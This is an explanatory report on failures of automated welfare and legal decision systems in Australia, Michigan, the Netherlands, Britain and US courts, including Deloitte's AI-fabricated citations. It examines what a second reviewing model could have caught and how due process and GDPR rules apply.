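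Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the next 13 on benefit. The tax office's figure for the year is A$13,000, which averages A$500 for each of the 26 fortnights. The person correctly reported no income while on benefit, but the system uses the A$500 average instead. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100 (both figures are invented), the system calculates an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total, when the person owes nothing.

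A reviewing model given the tax figure, the fortnightly reports and the averaging rule would have divided A$13,000 by 26, got A$500, and confirmed the debt. A second reviewer from another supplier would have done the same. A model could have objected only if it had the Social Security Act or a payslip showing when the job ended, and if its instructions let it question the rule as well as the arithmetic.

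In 2021 the court declared such a debt invalid if the government had relied solely on tax data and had no evidence that the person earned a steady fortnightly income. A model could apply that test fairly easily, since it would only have to look for that evidence in the file, but in 2015 it would have had to work out the test from the Act.

The people affected could correct the figures, but the burden of proof was on them. An automatic letter told them that their reports differed from the tax records and that they might owe money if they did not respond. Many struggled to find payslips and bank statements from years earlier.

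Under Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each, and recovered about A$751 million. It later cancelled the debts and promised refunds. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia approved a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million, on top of A$112 million from 2021. The judgment refers to many documented cases of deaths connected to the debts.

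### Warnings that the Australian government already had

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advised in late 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, officials at the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, told ministers of the advice that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March, the draft proposal for Cabinet stated that the plan needed no new legislation. The draft did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change.

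A model that compared the February document with the March one could have flagged the contradiction without knowing any social security law. Of all the errors in the history of Robodebt, this is probably the one a second model could most realistically have caught. But the flag would have gone to the people drafting the proposal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues in the other department while they were preparing the proposal. The investigation cleared four of the six people it examined.

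In its other adverse finding, the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that a second senior official intentionally misled a 2017 investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government. According to the earlier Royal Commission, a public inquiry, officials presented the 2014 legal advice as if it concerned a different proposal, and withheld the instructions to the lawyers that would have shown otherwise. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the system complied with the law.

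A reviewing model with the same documents as the Ombudsman would also have lacked the instructions. It might have generated a request for them, since legal advice is hard to interpret without the question it answers, but it could not have forced anyone to hand them over.

By the end of May 2017, about 29 decisions of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected income averaging as the basis for a debt. The government did not follow these decisions or appeal to a court to settle the question. Professor Whiteford, a policy expert who analysed the data for the Royal Commission, recalls in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he warned about the flaw in 2017 and found it hard to believe that officials had done this.

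A model that read every tribunal decision could have reported the pattern after the first few, but the department could already have learned of it from the cases it kept losing.

### Fraud findings by computer in Michigan

Michigan used its unemployment software, MiDAS, to decide that people had committed fraud. MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state reviewed some of these cases and found that 93% were wrong. The Associated Press (2017) specified that this figure was for cases the computer system had decided.

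The 93% figure does not apply to every accusation from those years. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes a further review of about 28,000 cases. By May, the agency had reversed 47.5% of those it had examined that year. In August the state announced it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

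The main fault was inferring fraud from evidence that did not establish it. A worker and an employer may report different earnings because of fraud, but also because of a typing error or a misunderstanding about dates. The plaintiffs in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* alleged that MiDAS treated an unanswered questionnaire as grounds for a fraud finding, and that it spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual earnings.

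A reviewing model could have helped here if it had been instructed to quote the evidence that a claimant meant to deceive the agency, because it would often have found none. This check requires much less legal knowledge than recognising that averaging is unlawful. But a model instructed to confirm that the two earnings figures differed and that no reply had arrived would have passed the same accusations.

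The agency could also have found the problem without a model, by having one official check ten accusations chosen at random. If 93% of the computer's accusations were wrong, about nine of the ten would have been wrong. The chance that at least half of the ten would have been right is about 3 in 10,000.

People also had trouble finding out what the agency was accusing them of. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that innocent people had received fines of tens of thousands of dollars, and that the state's auditor told the agency to explain its accusations better. In autumn 2015, about two years after MiDAS began making findings, the agency had said that employees would start double-checking them.

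### Who the Dutch tax authority chose to investigate

In the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, each investigated file could look sound even though the choice of files was discriminatory. The tax authority, which paid the benefit, used a self-learning model to score applications by risk, and staff examined those with high scores. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch national as one of its indicators, and that this was discriminatory and unlawful.

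A reviewing model that checks files one at a time might miss a bias caused by examining one group more often than another. Suppose two groups each contain 10,000 families, and 10% of the files in each group contain paperwork mistakes. The office examines 20% of the first group and 2% of the second, and finds 200 mistakes in the first and 20 in the second. All 220 are real, so the reviewing model would confirm every finding. If the office then trained its risk model on the number of mistakes found in each group, without allowing for how many files it had examined, the first group would look ten times as risky as the second.

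A reviewer could detect the bias only with data on all applicants, including the families nobody investigated, and a list of the risk model's inputs. Detecting it is a task for an audit of the whole system, which can use conventional statistics for most of the analysis.

The penalty was a separate fault, because parents who could not prove that they had paid a small part of their childcare costs often had to repay the entire benefit for the year. For example, a family that had received €10,000 and could not account for €300 might have to repay the full amount. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, and many fell deep into debt. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

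Before October 2019, a reviewing model with access to the statute and the case law might well have followed precedent and approved these demands, because the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted that the law required full repayment. The model could still have flagged that the penalty was 33 times the unexplained amount if somebody had asked it to look for disproportionate results.

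In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the tax authority's benefits office, advised that the office had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Managers did not follow the advice.

### British child benefit and the missing return flights

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the UK. In 2025 it used flight records from the Home Office to look for claimants who had moved abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what happened.

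A pilot in 2024 had gone well. Before contacting anyone, experienced staff removed people whose payroll records showed they still had a job in the UK. HMRC then opened 3,656 enquiries and found that 61% of the claimants were ineligible.

HMRC dropped the initial payroll check for the wider rollout, a decision staff made at a workshop in May 2025. It had planned to use experienced staff, but they were not available in time, and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. According to a government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*, the check was "inadvertently omitted". The travel data also covered five years instead of twelve months, a change HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

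By October HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments at the start of each one. The flight records included bookings for trips that people never took. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data* reports that one family had booked a holiday in Portugal in October 2023 but stayed at home because of a serious illness. HMRC wrote to them two years later. Another family missed their flight because their child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

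Other people had come home by ferry or train, which the data did not cover. Some had flown out of Northern Ireland and returned across the land border with Ireland. Of the 826 claimants in Northern Ireland who received enquiries, 744 were eligible.

HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, decided to suspend payments. This did not protect claimants, because suspension was the standard first step and staff did not have to check for a UK job beforehand.

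HMRC's chief executive gave the latest results in a letter to Parliament (Marks, 2026). By 27 July 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of the claimants as eligible and about 9,300 as ineligible. It estimates that the exercise protected about £60 million of public money.

When HMRC ran a simpler version of the payroll check that autumn, it reinstated 5,327 people, about 37% of those it eventually found eligible. A reviewing model with the same payroll records would probably have caught a similar share. For many of the other 9,000, the evidence was in documents that HMRC did not have, partly because the payroll system does not cover self-employed people. The 37% is approximate because HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so some of those it found eligible may not have been.

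Testing the model during the rollout would have been difficult too. At the end of November 2025, only 8% of the closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the latest figures. HMRC had closed the cases of eligible people first, so if it had used the cases closed by November as ground truth, it would have greatly overestimated the share of wrong suspensions.

HMRC's letters asked claimants for return tickets, a school letter, bank statements and a summary from their doctor. HMRC knew that the flight data included cancelled trips, and claimants who had never left could not supply a return ticket. A reviewing model that compared the letter with HMRC's own list of flaws in the data might have caught this before any letters were sent. HMRC also sent a 14-page form with 73 questions to everyone whose records showed travel to the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries),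 without first testing the form or consulting its own customer service specialists.

HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026 with a payroll check and data on ferries and trains. Claimants now have at least a month to respond before they lose any money. Of the roughly 650 new cases closed by late July, just over half still concerned people who were entitled to the benefit. The extra month helps those people more than a small improvement in accuracy would.

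### Court orders that nobody had reviewed

In 2025 two US federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, withdrew orders that contained invented material. According to MeriTalk, Wingate's order named parties who were not in the case and referred to declarations by four people who had nothing to do with the case. Neals's order attributed false quotations to the defendants. In letters described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, both judges admitted that their staff had used generative AI. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that one of Wingate's law clerks had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, and that the litigants pointed out the errors.

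Both judges wrote that the decisions had not gone through their chambers' normal review, according to Reuters (2025), and FedScoop reports that the drafts went onto the public dockets before anyone had reviewed them. The orders are therefore weak evidence that people fail to notice invented text.

A reviewing model could have caught many of these errors if it had been given the list of parties, the documents filed in the case, and the text of the laws and judgments that the draft quoted. Conventional software could do some of the checks, such as comparing names with the list of parties or searching for an exact quotation. Deloitte's 2025 audit of a later Australian welfare system contained similar errors. A check that staff had to remember to run would have been as easy to skip as the human one, so it would have helped only if the filing system refused any order that had not been through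 it.

Wingate now requires an independent review of every draft and a printout of each cited case, according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight*. Neals has banned staff from drafting opinions with AI and added several levels of review.

### What each kind of fault would have required

The faults in these cases fall into six kinds. The last two columns are judgments about what might have happened, since nobody tested a reviewing model on any of these systems.

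| Fault | Example | What a reviewing model would have needed | Who could have acted on a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful rule | Robodebt's income averaging | The Social Security Act and the 2014 legal advice | Ministers and department heads, but not staff handling single debts |
| Wrong or missing data | Flights that British claimants never took | Payroll, ferry and train records, and claimants' own documents | Staff for a single claim, but no named senior official for the whole exercise |
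| Unsupported inference | Michigan's fraud findings | Instructions to look for evidence of intent | Agency managers, but no employee had to approve each computer finding |
| Biased selection | Nationality in the Dutch risk model | The model's inputs and data on all applicants | Managers at the tax authority |
| Failed notice | Michigan's unclear accusations and HMRC's 73-question form | The letters, and records of who received and understood them | The agencies, which controlled their own letters |
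| Invented text | The withdrawn court orders | The case documents and the sources quoted | The judge, before the order was filed |

Invented text is the easiest of these faults to catch by comparing one draft with its sources, while unlawful rules and biased selection rarely show in a single file. An agency whose reviewing model checks one case at a time would therefore be best protected against invented text, which affected the fewest people in these cases.

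When people do not read or understand a notice, the system's other faults are harder to find. Someone who does not understand an accusation cannot easily point out that it is wrong, and an agency may take their silence as agreement. This is partly why people have a legal right to notice. A reviewing model can judge whether a letter explains the decision, but not whether the person opened it.

More flags would have achieved little where nobody was willing or able to act on them. Robodebt continued even though lawyers, tribunals and an outside expert had all objected to averaging. At HMRC, an internal audit found that no senior official was responsible for the exercise and no committee was responsible for approving its expansion. HMRC realised around mid-October 2025 that something was wrong, because many claimants were calling, but in the week beginning 20 October it opened 5,240 new enquiries,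 more than in any other week.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made several recommendations that would also help a reviewing model. It wanted Cabinet proposals to include any legal advice on whether the law has to change, and departments to tell senior officials about important tribunal decisions. It also recommended that agencies open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The recommendation on auditing does not mention a power to stop a system that fails an audit.

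An agency can decide in advance how many errors will stop a system. HMRC opened about 2,000 enquiries before it expanded the exercise in mid-September 2025. If those claimants resembled the rest, a payroll check at that point would have found that about 450 of them had jobs in the UK. Under a rule that suspensions stop when more than 5% of claimants are found to have a UK job, HMRC would have had to investigate before it suspended payments to nearly 22,000 more families.

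## The Australian welfare audit that contained AI errors

After Robodebt, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations found faults in another automated welfare system and hired the consulting firm Deloitte to test whether the system followed the law. Deloitte used AI in the review. Its report, dated July 2025, cited books that do not exist and attributed to a judge words that are not in the court's orders. Letters and emails that the government later released show how people at both the firm and the department missed the errors.

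### The penalty system that Deloitte tested

The audit examined the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises people on unemployment payments who miss obligations such as job applications and appointments. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the corrected version of the audit report, explains how the penalties work. Someone who misses an obligation can have their payment suspended and receive a demerit point. After five demerits in six active months, and two reviews of whether they are able to meet their requirements, they enter a penalty zone. There, they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' for the second. A third failure ends the payment, and they must wait four weeks before reapplying.

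Employment service providers report what people have done, and software turns many of those reports into penalties. In the last quarter of 2024 about 641,000 people a month were subject to the rules, and about 30% had a payment suspended.

Between July 2023 and May 2024 the department discovered defects that had harmed at least 1,326 people. Some of the defects had been in the software since its launch in 2018. The department engaged Deloitte on 23 December 2024 to compare the system's code with legislation and policy, and to assess how well officials controlled the system.

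### Two separate uses of AI

Deloitte described its use of AI in a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance (2025) released under freedom of information law. The first use was to analyse the system's code. Deloitte proposed this, and the employment department assessed the proposal and agreed to a set of tools based on ChatGPT. The department licensed the tools and ran them on its own cloud account. The corrected report identifies the model as GPT-4o and lists it as part of the work to check whether the code could be matched to the system's requirements.

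The team used AI a second time when preparing the documents for release. It used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house AI platform, to shorten a summary of *Amato v Commonwealth*, the 2019 case in which the court's consent orders established that a Robodebt debt had no proper basis. It also used them to complete the report's citations in a standard style from a list of sources and the draft citations.

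Using a model to complete citations is risky because it may supply a missing title or page number from memory, and such details, like the birthdays that Kalai and his co-authors studied, follow no pattern. The reference for one of the invented books listed a real author, Lisa Burton Crawford, a real publisher, Federation Press, and the date 2021. Deloitte's corrected reference is to a chapter that Crawford co-wrote in a 2021 book from the same publisher. The model may have had part of that reference and made up the rest, but the letter does not include the draft citations that would confirm this.

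### What was wrong in the first version

Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) include questions in which a journalist identified the main errors. The last column of the table gives a judgment about which check would have exposed each error.

| First version of the report | What the journalist found | Check that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Two books by Crawford, one of them cited on five pages | Crawford confirmed that neither exists | Search the publisher's catalogue |
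| A 2012 article by Carolyn Adams | It does not appear to exist | Look up the journal issue |
| A quotation from "Justice Davis" in *Amato*, paragraphs 25 and 26 | The judge is Davies, and the orders contain neither the words nor those paragraphs | Search the orders for the exact words |
| A 2021 case number for *Amato* | The number belongs to an unrelated migration case | Look up the number |
| An article by Terry Carney | The title is wrong, and the real article argues against a position close to the report's | Read the article |

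The invented quotation would have been hard to spot by reading alone. It had the judge saying that officials need evidence before deciding that someone owes a debt, which is close to what the real orders establish. A reviewing model that was asked whether the passage stated the law correctly might well have approved it.

The Carney article exists, so confirming that the source is real is not enough to check the citation. Deloitte replied that the conflict with Carney's argument was "largely academic", and someone would have to read both the report and the article to judge that claim.

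### How the errors came to light

Three days before the report was due, a department official emailed Deloitte a list of broken web links and page number problems in the draft's footnotes, according to a second set of documents from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). The citations of the invented books and article had no links, so testing links could not expose them.

The department published the report on 14 August, according to Johnson (2025) in *Deloitte to part repay government over dodgy AI report*. An outside academic, identified in VT News' *Deloitte to Repay Final Instalment Over AI Errors* as Christopher Rudge of the University of Sydney, noticed the errors and contacted the *Australian Financial Review*. The newspaper first questioned the department on 22 August. That afternoon Deloitte drafted a press statement maintaining that "the content of each article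 referenced is accurate" and that a few titles did not fully match their sources. Five days later the journalist asked about the quotation from *Amato*.

The department then checked the references one by one. It flagged about a third of the roughly 140 entries for the final report, many for minor faults such as an outdated edition.

The department's manual check was also inconsistent. The report cited the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation of Robodebt five times under the wrong report number. The department flagged three of these citations and marked the other two as accurate. In a companion document, it also passed a citation that gave the wrong law journal for a real article. If an agency tested a reviewing model against results like these, a model that caught all five wrong numbers would appear to have raised two false alarms.

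Deloitte gave two accounts of its review. In the September letter, it wrote that staff had checked the AI output before using it, correcting some errors but missing others. On 14 October, its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, wrote in Deloitte's *Apology* (2025) that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both accounts may be true. If staff did the review properly and still missed invented books, they needed a better method, such as looking up every source. If they skipped part of it, Deloitte needed a way to stop a report from going out unchecked.

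Deloitte and the employment department also disagreed about what the firm had disclosed. Deloitte told the finance department that it had told the employment department what caused the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, replied on 8 September that Deloitte had apologised for the errors but had never attributed them to AI. According to a newspaper story reproduced by Media Dragon (2025), Deloitte later clarified that it had not initially told the department about using AI.

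Rishniw asked for the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the reported A$440,000 fee. The department confirmed in October that Deloitte would repay it. Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, called for a full refund.

The corrected report is dated 26 September and appeared on the department's website on 3 October. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, counted more than a dozen deletions of non-existent references and footnotes. The department described the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes" on its web page, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025). It replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections.

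Deloitte's chief risk officer had directed the review behind the September version, but the corrected report still contains mistakes that a reader can find without any outside source. For example, it states that about 192,915 people received demerits over a quarter, "or 48,228 per month". The monthly figure is the total divided by four, but a quarter has three months. On the same page, a figure from the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), a welfare advocacy group, is footnoted to the department's data, while the footnote citing the group's own analysis is attached to a sentence in the next paragraph. It is unclear whether a person or a model made these mistakes. A reviewing model asked to recalculate every figure and match each footnote to its sentence would have had a good chance of finding both.

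### What the audit and the Ombudsman found about the penalties

Deloitte's findings about the penalty system were severe. The firm compared 368 of the system's business rules (the instructions the software is supposed to follow) with the code, legislation and policy.

| Rating | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully met | 83 | 23% |
| Partially met | 192 | 52% |
| Not met | 62 | 17% |
| No evidence | 31 | 8% |

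The audit rated the system "not effective" at following law and policy, and gave its technical performance and governance the same rating. For example, the department decided on 24 September 2024 to stop one kind of cancellation, but the software cancelled another 45 people's payments over the next three months. Deloitte warned that these ratings were partly subjective because the department had no record linking each rule to the law. When somebody complained, officials had to reconstruct from the software how it had reached the decision.

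The report also gives a detected error rate below 0.01%, which Deloitte considered too low to justify suspending the whole system. The rate compares the 1,326 people harmed by known defects with all the cases processed over five years, including those in which nobody lost a payment. It excludes undetected errors, although the audit's main finding was that the department could not reliably trace its decisions. Deloitte contrasted the rate with human error rates, citing research on spreadsheets.

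The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, published in August 2025, is about the cancellation of jobseekers' payments for persistent failure to meet their obligations. Until 2022, decision-makers had to cancel or reduce payments in such cases. Michael West Media's *Shadows of robodebt as welfare unlawfully cancelled* (2025) reports that a law passed that year required a person to consider the jobseeker's circumstances first. The software still cancelled 964 people's payments automatically between April 2022 and July 2024. The Ombudsman found these cancellations unlawful.

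As with Robodebt, a reviewing model that checked each case only against the system's own rules could have passed all 964. To catch the problem, it would have needed the amended law and a record of whether anyone had considered the person's circumstances. The department had also not set up the safeguards for automation that the law required, according to InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*. The department and Services Australia, the agency that makes the payments, accepted all seven of the Ombudsman's recommendations.

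A second investigation, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), examined how the agencies corrected wrongful cancellations and supervised employment service providers. ACOSS (2025), which had complained to the Ombudsman, reports that the investigation found providers' failure to properly record people's circumstances had led to wrongful cancellations and suspensions. A model that checked those cases against the providers' records would have had the same gaps in its evidence.

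### The penalties since the audit

The department had paused the cancellations and payment reductions in stages between July 2024 and March 2025. The government later announced A$44 million for repairs and human decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026).

Two parts of the system restarted on 26 October 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Assuring integrity targeted compliance framework*. The department can again suspend payments to people who refuse work, and cancel payments to suspended people who do not get back in touch within four weeks. The software had cancelled 45 payments under the second power after the department decided to stop such cancellations. Simon Duggan, the department's secretary, wrote in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful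 administration* that the other penalties would stay paused until safeguards were in place, including human involvement where the law requires it. The department expects to resume those penalties in early 2027.

The department planned to start inviting people affected by wrongful cancellations to claim compensation in October 2026. The legally required safeguards for automation were still in draft when cancellations resumed. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) and four other groups objected that the department had not shown how it would prevent unlawful decisions. They point out that the department cancelled more than 80,000 payments under these rules in one year before the pause.

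### Whether the code analysis is reliable

The errors that Deloitte attributed to AI came from the citation and summary work, so they do not show that the code analysis was wrong. The code tools also had the department's software to examine, while the citation tools may have had to fill gaps from their training data. The Ombudsman separately found that the software had departed from the law, which supports the audit's general conclusion but not its ratings of individual rules.

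But the absence of known errors in the code analysis is weak evidence that there were none. Deloitte admitted in the September letter that its review of the output of both sets of tools had missed errors, and it did not distinguish between the two. The errors that came to light were also the easiest for outsiders to find, since anyone can search for a book. Checking a rating of one of the 368 rules requires the code and the department's rule documents.

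The first version of Deloitte's report did not mention the approved code tools. The corrected version names the model and its host, but the methodology chapter does not state how many ratings relied on the model's output or how people checked them. The note on corrections at the front of the report does not mention AI. A reader could easily conclude that the code tools caused the errors, since they are the only AI that the methodology chapter describes.

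Deloitte maintains that the corrections do not affect its findings. This is plausible for the findings based on code and interviews, but less convincing where the report relies on academic literature. For example, the corrected report replaces the non-existent Adams article with a real one by the same author about the structure of Australia's information commissioner's office. The report cites this article, among several other sources, for a sentence about handling complex welfare cases flexibly. The article would pass a check that it exists, but it probably does not support the sentence.

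The case also shows a weakness in Caputo's proposal that courts should defer to audits of government AI, because an audit can need checking as much as the system it examines. The department could check this audit by having people rate a sample of the 368 rules again without seeing the original ratings. Two people should rate each rule, to show how often raters disagree simply because their opinions differ. The sample could include all 83 rules rated "fully met", since a mistake there could leave an unlawful rule in use.

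## What due process requires of a review

Due process gives Keller rights in her individual case, such as a notice she can understand and a chance to answer it. She has to rely on these rights to find out whether the agency should have refused her, because even a faultless audit of its software would not show that. A reviewing model can help an agency respect them, but only a person can fulfil some.

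### The hearing in *Goldberg v. Kelly*

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that New York City officials had to give welfare recipients a hearing before ending their payments. The hearing did not have to resemble a trial, and the decision-maker did not have to write a full opinion. In a footnote to *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court listed the six things such a hearing must include. The last two columns apply that list to a reviewing model.

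| Requirement | What a reviewing model could do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Timely notice with detailed reasons | Check that the letter gives reasons and a deadline | Send it before the payments stop |
| A chance to confront adverse witnesses and to present arguments and evidence orally | Compare the person's evidence with the draft | Listen, and allow questions |
| A lawyer, if the person hires one | Nothing directly | Let the lawyer take part |
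| An impartial decision-maker | Look for similar cases with different outcomes | Appoint somebody who did not make the first decision |
| A decision based only on the law and the evidence at the hearing | Flag statements that the hearing record does not support | Decide on that basis |
| A statement of the reasons and the evidence relied on | Check that each reason has a source | Give the reasons they acted on |

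On impartiality, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that an official is not always disqualified by earlier involvement in a case, but should not have helped make the decision under review. Suppose Keller appeals, and the agency uses the same model that wrote her refusal to draft the appeal ruling. A new official signs the ruling, so the agency has formally followed the rule. But the official starts from a draft by the same model, and the models that Jin and colleagues tested readily accepted their own errors.

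*Goldberg* and *Mathews* both concerned people already receiving benefits. Keller is a new applicant, so an American court would first have to decide whether the same protection covers her. The comparison would be simpler if the agency had been paying her for some months and the draft letter ended the payments.

### Weighing a second model under *Mathews v. Eldridge*

Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote that it had tentatively decided he was no longer disabled. The letter gave reasons and offered him time to send more information. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine rather than a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence. When it ended his benefits, he sued because it had not given him a hearing first.

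The Court ruled against him. He could have had a hearing afterwards, with back payments if he won. To decide how much procedure a person is due, the Court weighed three factors, which American courts still use:

1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedures, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

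A reviewing model does not change the first factor. The Court thought that disabled workers usually had less at stake than people on welfare, because disability benefits do not depend on financial need. Keller could still go months without an income.

Under the second factor, the value of a reviewing model depends on how many wrongful refusals it removes. Catching overpayments saves public money but doesn't protect claimants from losing benefits. Suppose 20,000 of the agency's 100,000 drafts are refusals, and 1,000 of those are wrong. The reviewer also flags 5% of the correct refusals. Each flag takes an official half an hour to check, and officials correct every error the reviewer flags.

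| Catch rate for wrongful refusals | Wrongful refusals corrected | Wrongful refusals left | Flags to check | Staff time per correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 200 | 1,750 | 1.1 hours |
| 20% | 200 | 800 | 1,150 | 2.9 hours |
| 5% | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 10 hours |

In the last row, officials would find as many errors by checking 1,000 refusals at random. The table also covers part of the third factor, since a weak reviewer takes more staff time for each person it helps. An agency that knows only its reviewer's overall catch rate cannot tell which row applies, and would struggle to show a court that the check has much value.

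The second factor in *Mathews v. Eldridge* also covers "substitute" safeguards, so an agency might argue that a good reviewing model makes hearings less necessary. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 wrongful refusals come from faults in the record, such as a letter in another claimant's file, and the reviewer catches none of these but 80% of the other 700. That leaves 440 wrongful refusals, 300 of them from faults in the record. The claimant is often the only person who could point out such a fault, so although a hearing would have fewer errors to correct, the agency would need to hear from the claimant to correct most of them.

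The Court accepted a written procedure in Eldridge's case partly because people in his position could see all the information the agency relied on and respond before their payments stopped. An agency that gave Keller the same opportunity might well learn about the specialist's letter from her reply. A second model that reads the file without consulting her does not replace that opportunity.

More than accuracy is also at stake in a hearing. Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, criticised the *Mathews* test for focusing on technique and neglecting the values that due process serves. A claimant may reasonably want an official to listen to her even if a model would reach the right answer without her, and that interest is hard to measure with catch rates.

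### Instructions that work like rules

The reviewing model's instructions can also affect Keller's rights. Carnat's *Automation as Delegation of Power* begins with the legal scholar Danielle Citron's argument, in her 2008 article *Technological Due Process*, that automated systems in effect take over some of an agency's power to make rules. The programmers who translate a policy into code have to settle questions the policy left open, usually without the public debate that a new rule would receive.

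The same can happen when somebody writes a prompt. Some of the criteria at MagicSchool required the judge models to pass any output that came down to a judgment call. In a benefits office, the same instruction would let doubtful refusals through. If an agency announced a policy of resolving doubts against claimants, people would probably object, but few would notice the same policy in a prompt.

An agency could publish the legal criteria in its reviewer's instructions and withhold any parts it had good reason to keep private, such as examples that would help an attacker. Citron also proposed that officials who conduct hearings should explain in detail why they relied on an automated system. An official who had to do this for Keller's refusal would need a better reason than a second model having approved it.

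### Why a second model is not human intervention

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This would include a benefit refusal. The law allows exceptions, with safeguards.

Checking an output with a second model is also automated processing. If one model drafts Keller's refusal letter, another approves it and the software sends it, no person has taken part. Adding more models, even from different suppliers, does not change this.

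The official's signature may not be enough. Carullo (2023), in *Large Language Models for Transparent and Intelligible AI-Assisted Public Decision-Making*, argues that a decision is not "solely" automated as long as a person with the competence and authority to intervene genuinely does so. Carnat notes that Article 22 also covers decisions that a person merely rubber-stamps. Keller's official has 41 cases to clear, which in a working day of seven and a half hours leaves about 11 minutes for each, including one with a ninety-page file.

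The official who gives final approval may have no practical means of repeating the searches behind the draft. Galetta and Hofmann, in *Evolving AI-based Automation*, compare such arrangements to a *trompe-l'oeil*, a painting that creates an illusion of depth. Overruling the software also takes more work than following it. A reviewing model can make this worse, because an official who disagrees with the draft has to overrule two systems.

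The 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union concerned a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. By analogy, if officials nearly always sign what the reviewing model passes, a court might treat the models' combined output as the decision. But the Court did not decide this, because the case concerned a score rather than one model's check of another's draft.

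Britain changed its version of these rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the changes have applied since February 2026. A decision counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in making it. The Act lets organisations make such decisions more freely than before, but they must tell people about the decisions and let them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits apply to sensitive information such as health records, which make up much of Keller's file. If she asked for human intervention, the agency could not provide it by rerunning the reviewing model.

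A reviewing model can still make a person's intervention more effective. A flag reading "page 63: specialist expects no return to work within two years" would let an official with 11 minutes for the file find its most important fact. The official could then reverse the refusal, which is the kind of involvement the law is meant to ensure.

### What an explanation has to contain

People can also ask how an automated decision came about. The Court of Justice's 2025 judgment in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria*, another credit-scoring case, concerns the GDPR's right to "meaningful information" about the logic involved. Carnat explains that this information must describe the procedures and principles "actually applied" to people and enable them to express their view and contest the decision.

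Under this standard, Keller would need to know that the software counted only the months since her injury, because she would then know what to dispute. A general statement that two AI systems assess every claim would not be enough, and neither would the reviewing model's source code, which she could not use.

If a decision based on a high-risk AI system significantly and adversely affects somebody's health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. This right also applies when an official played a real part in the decision. High-risk systems under the Act include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits.

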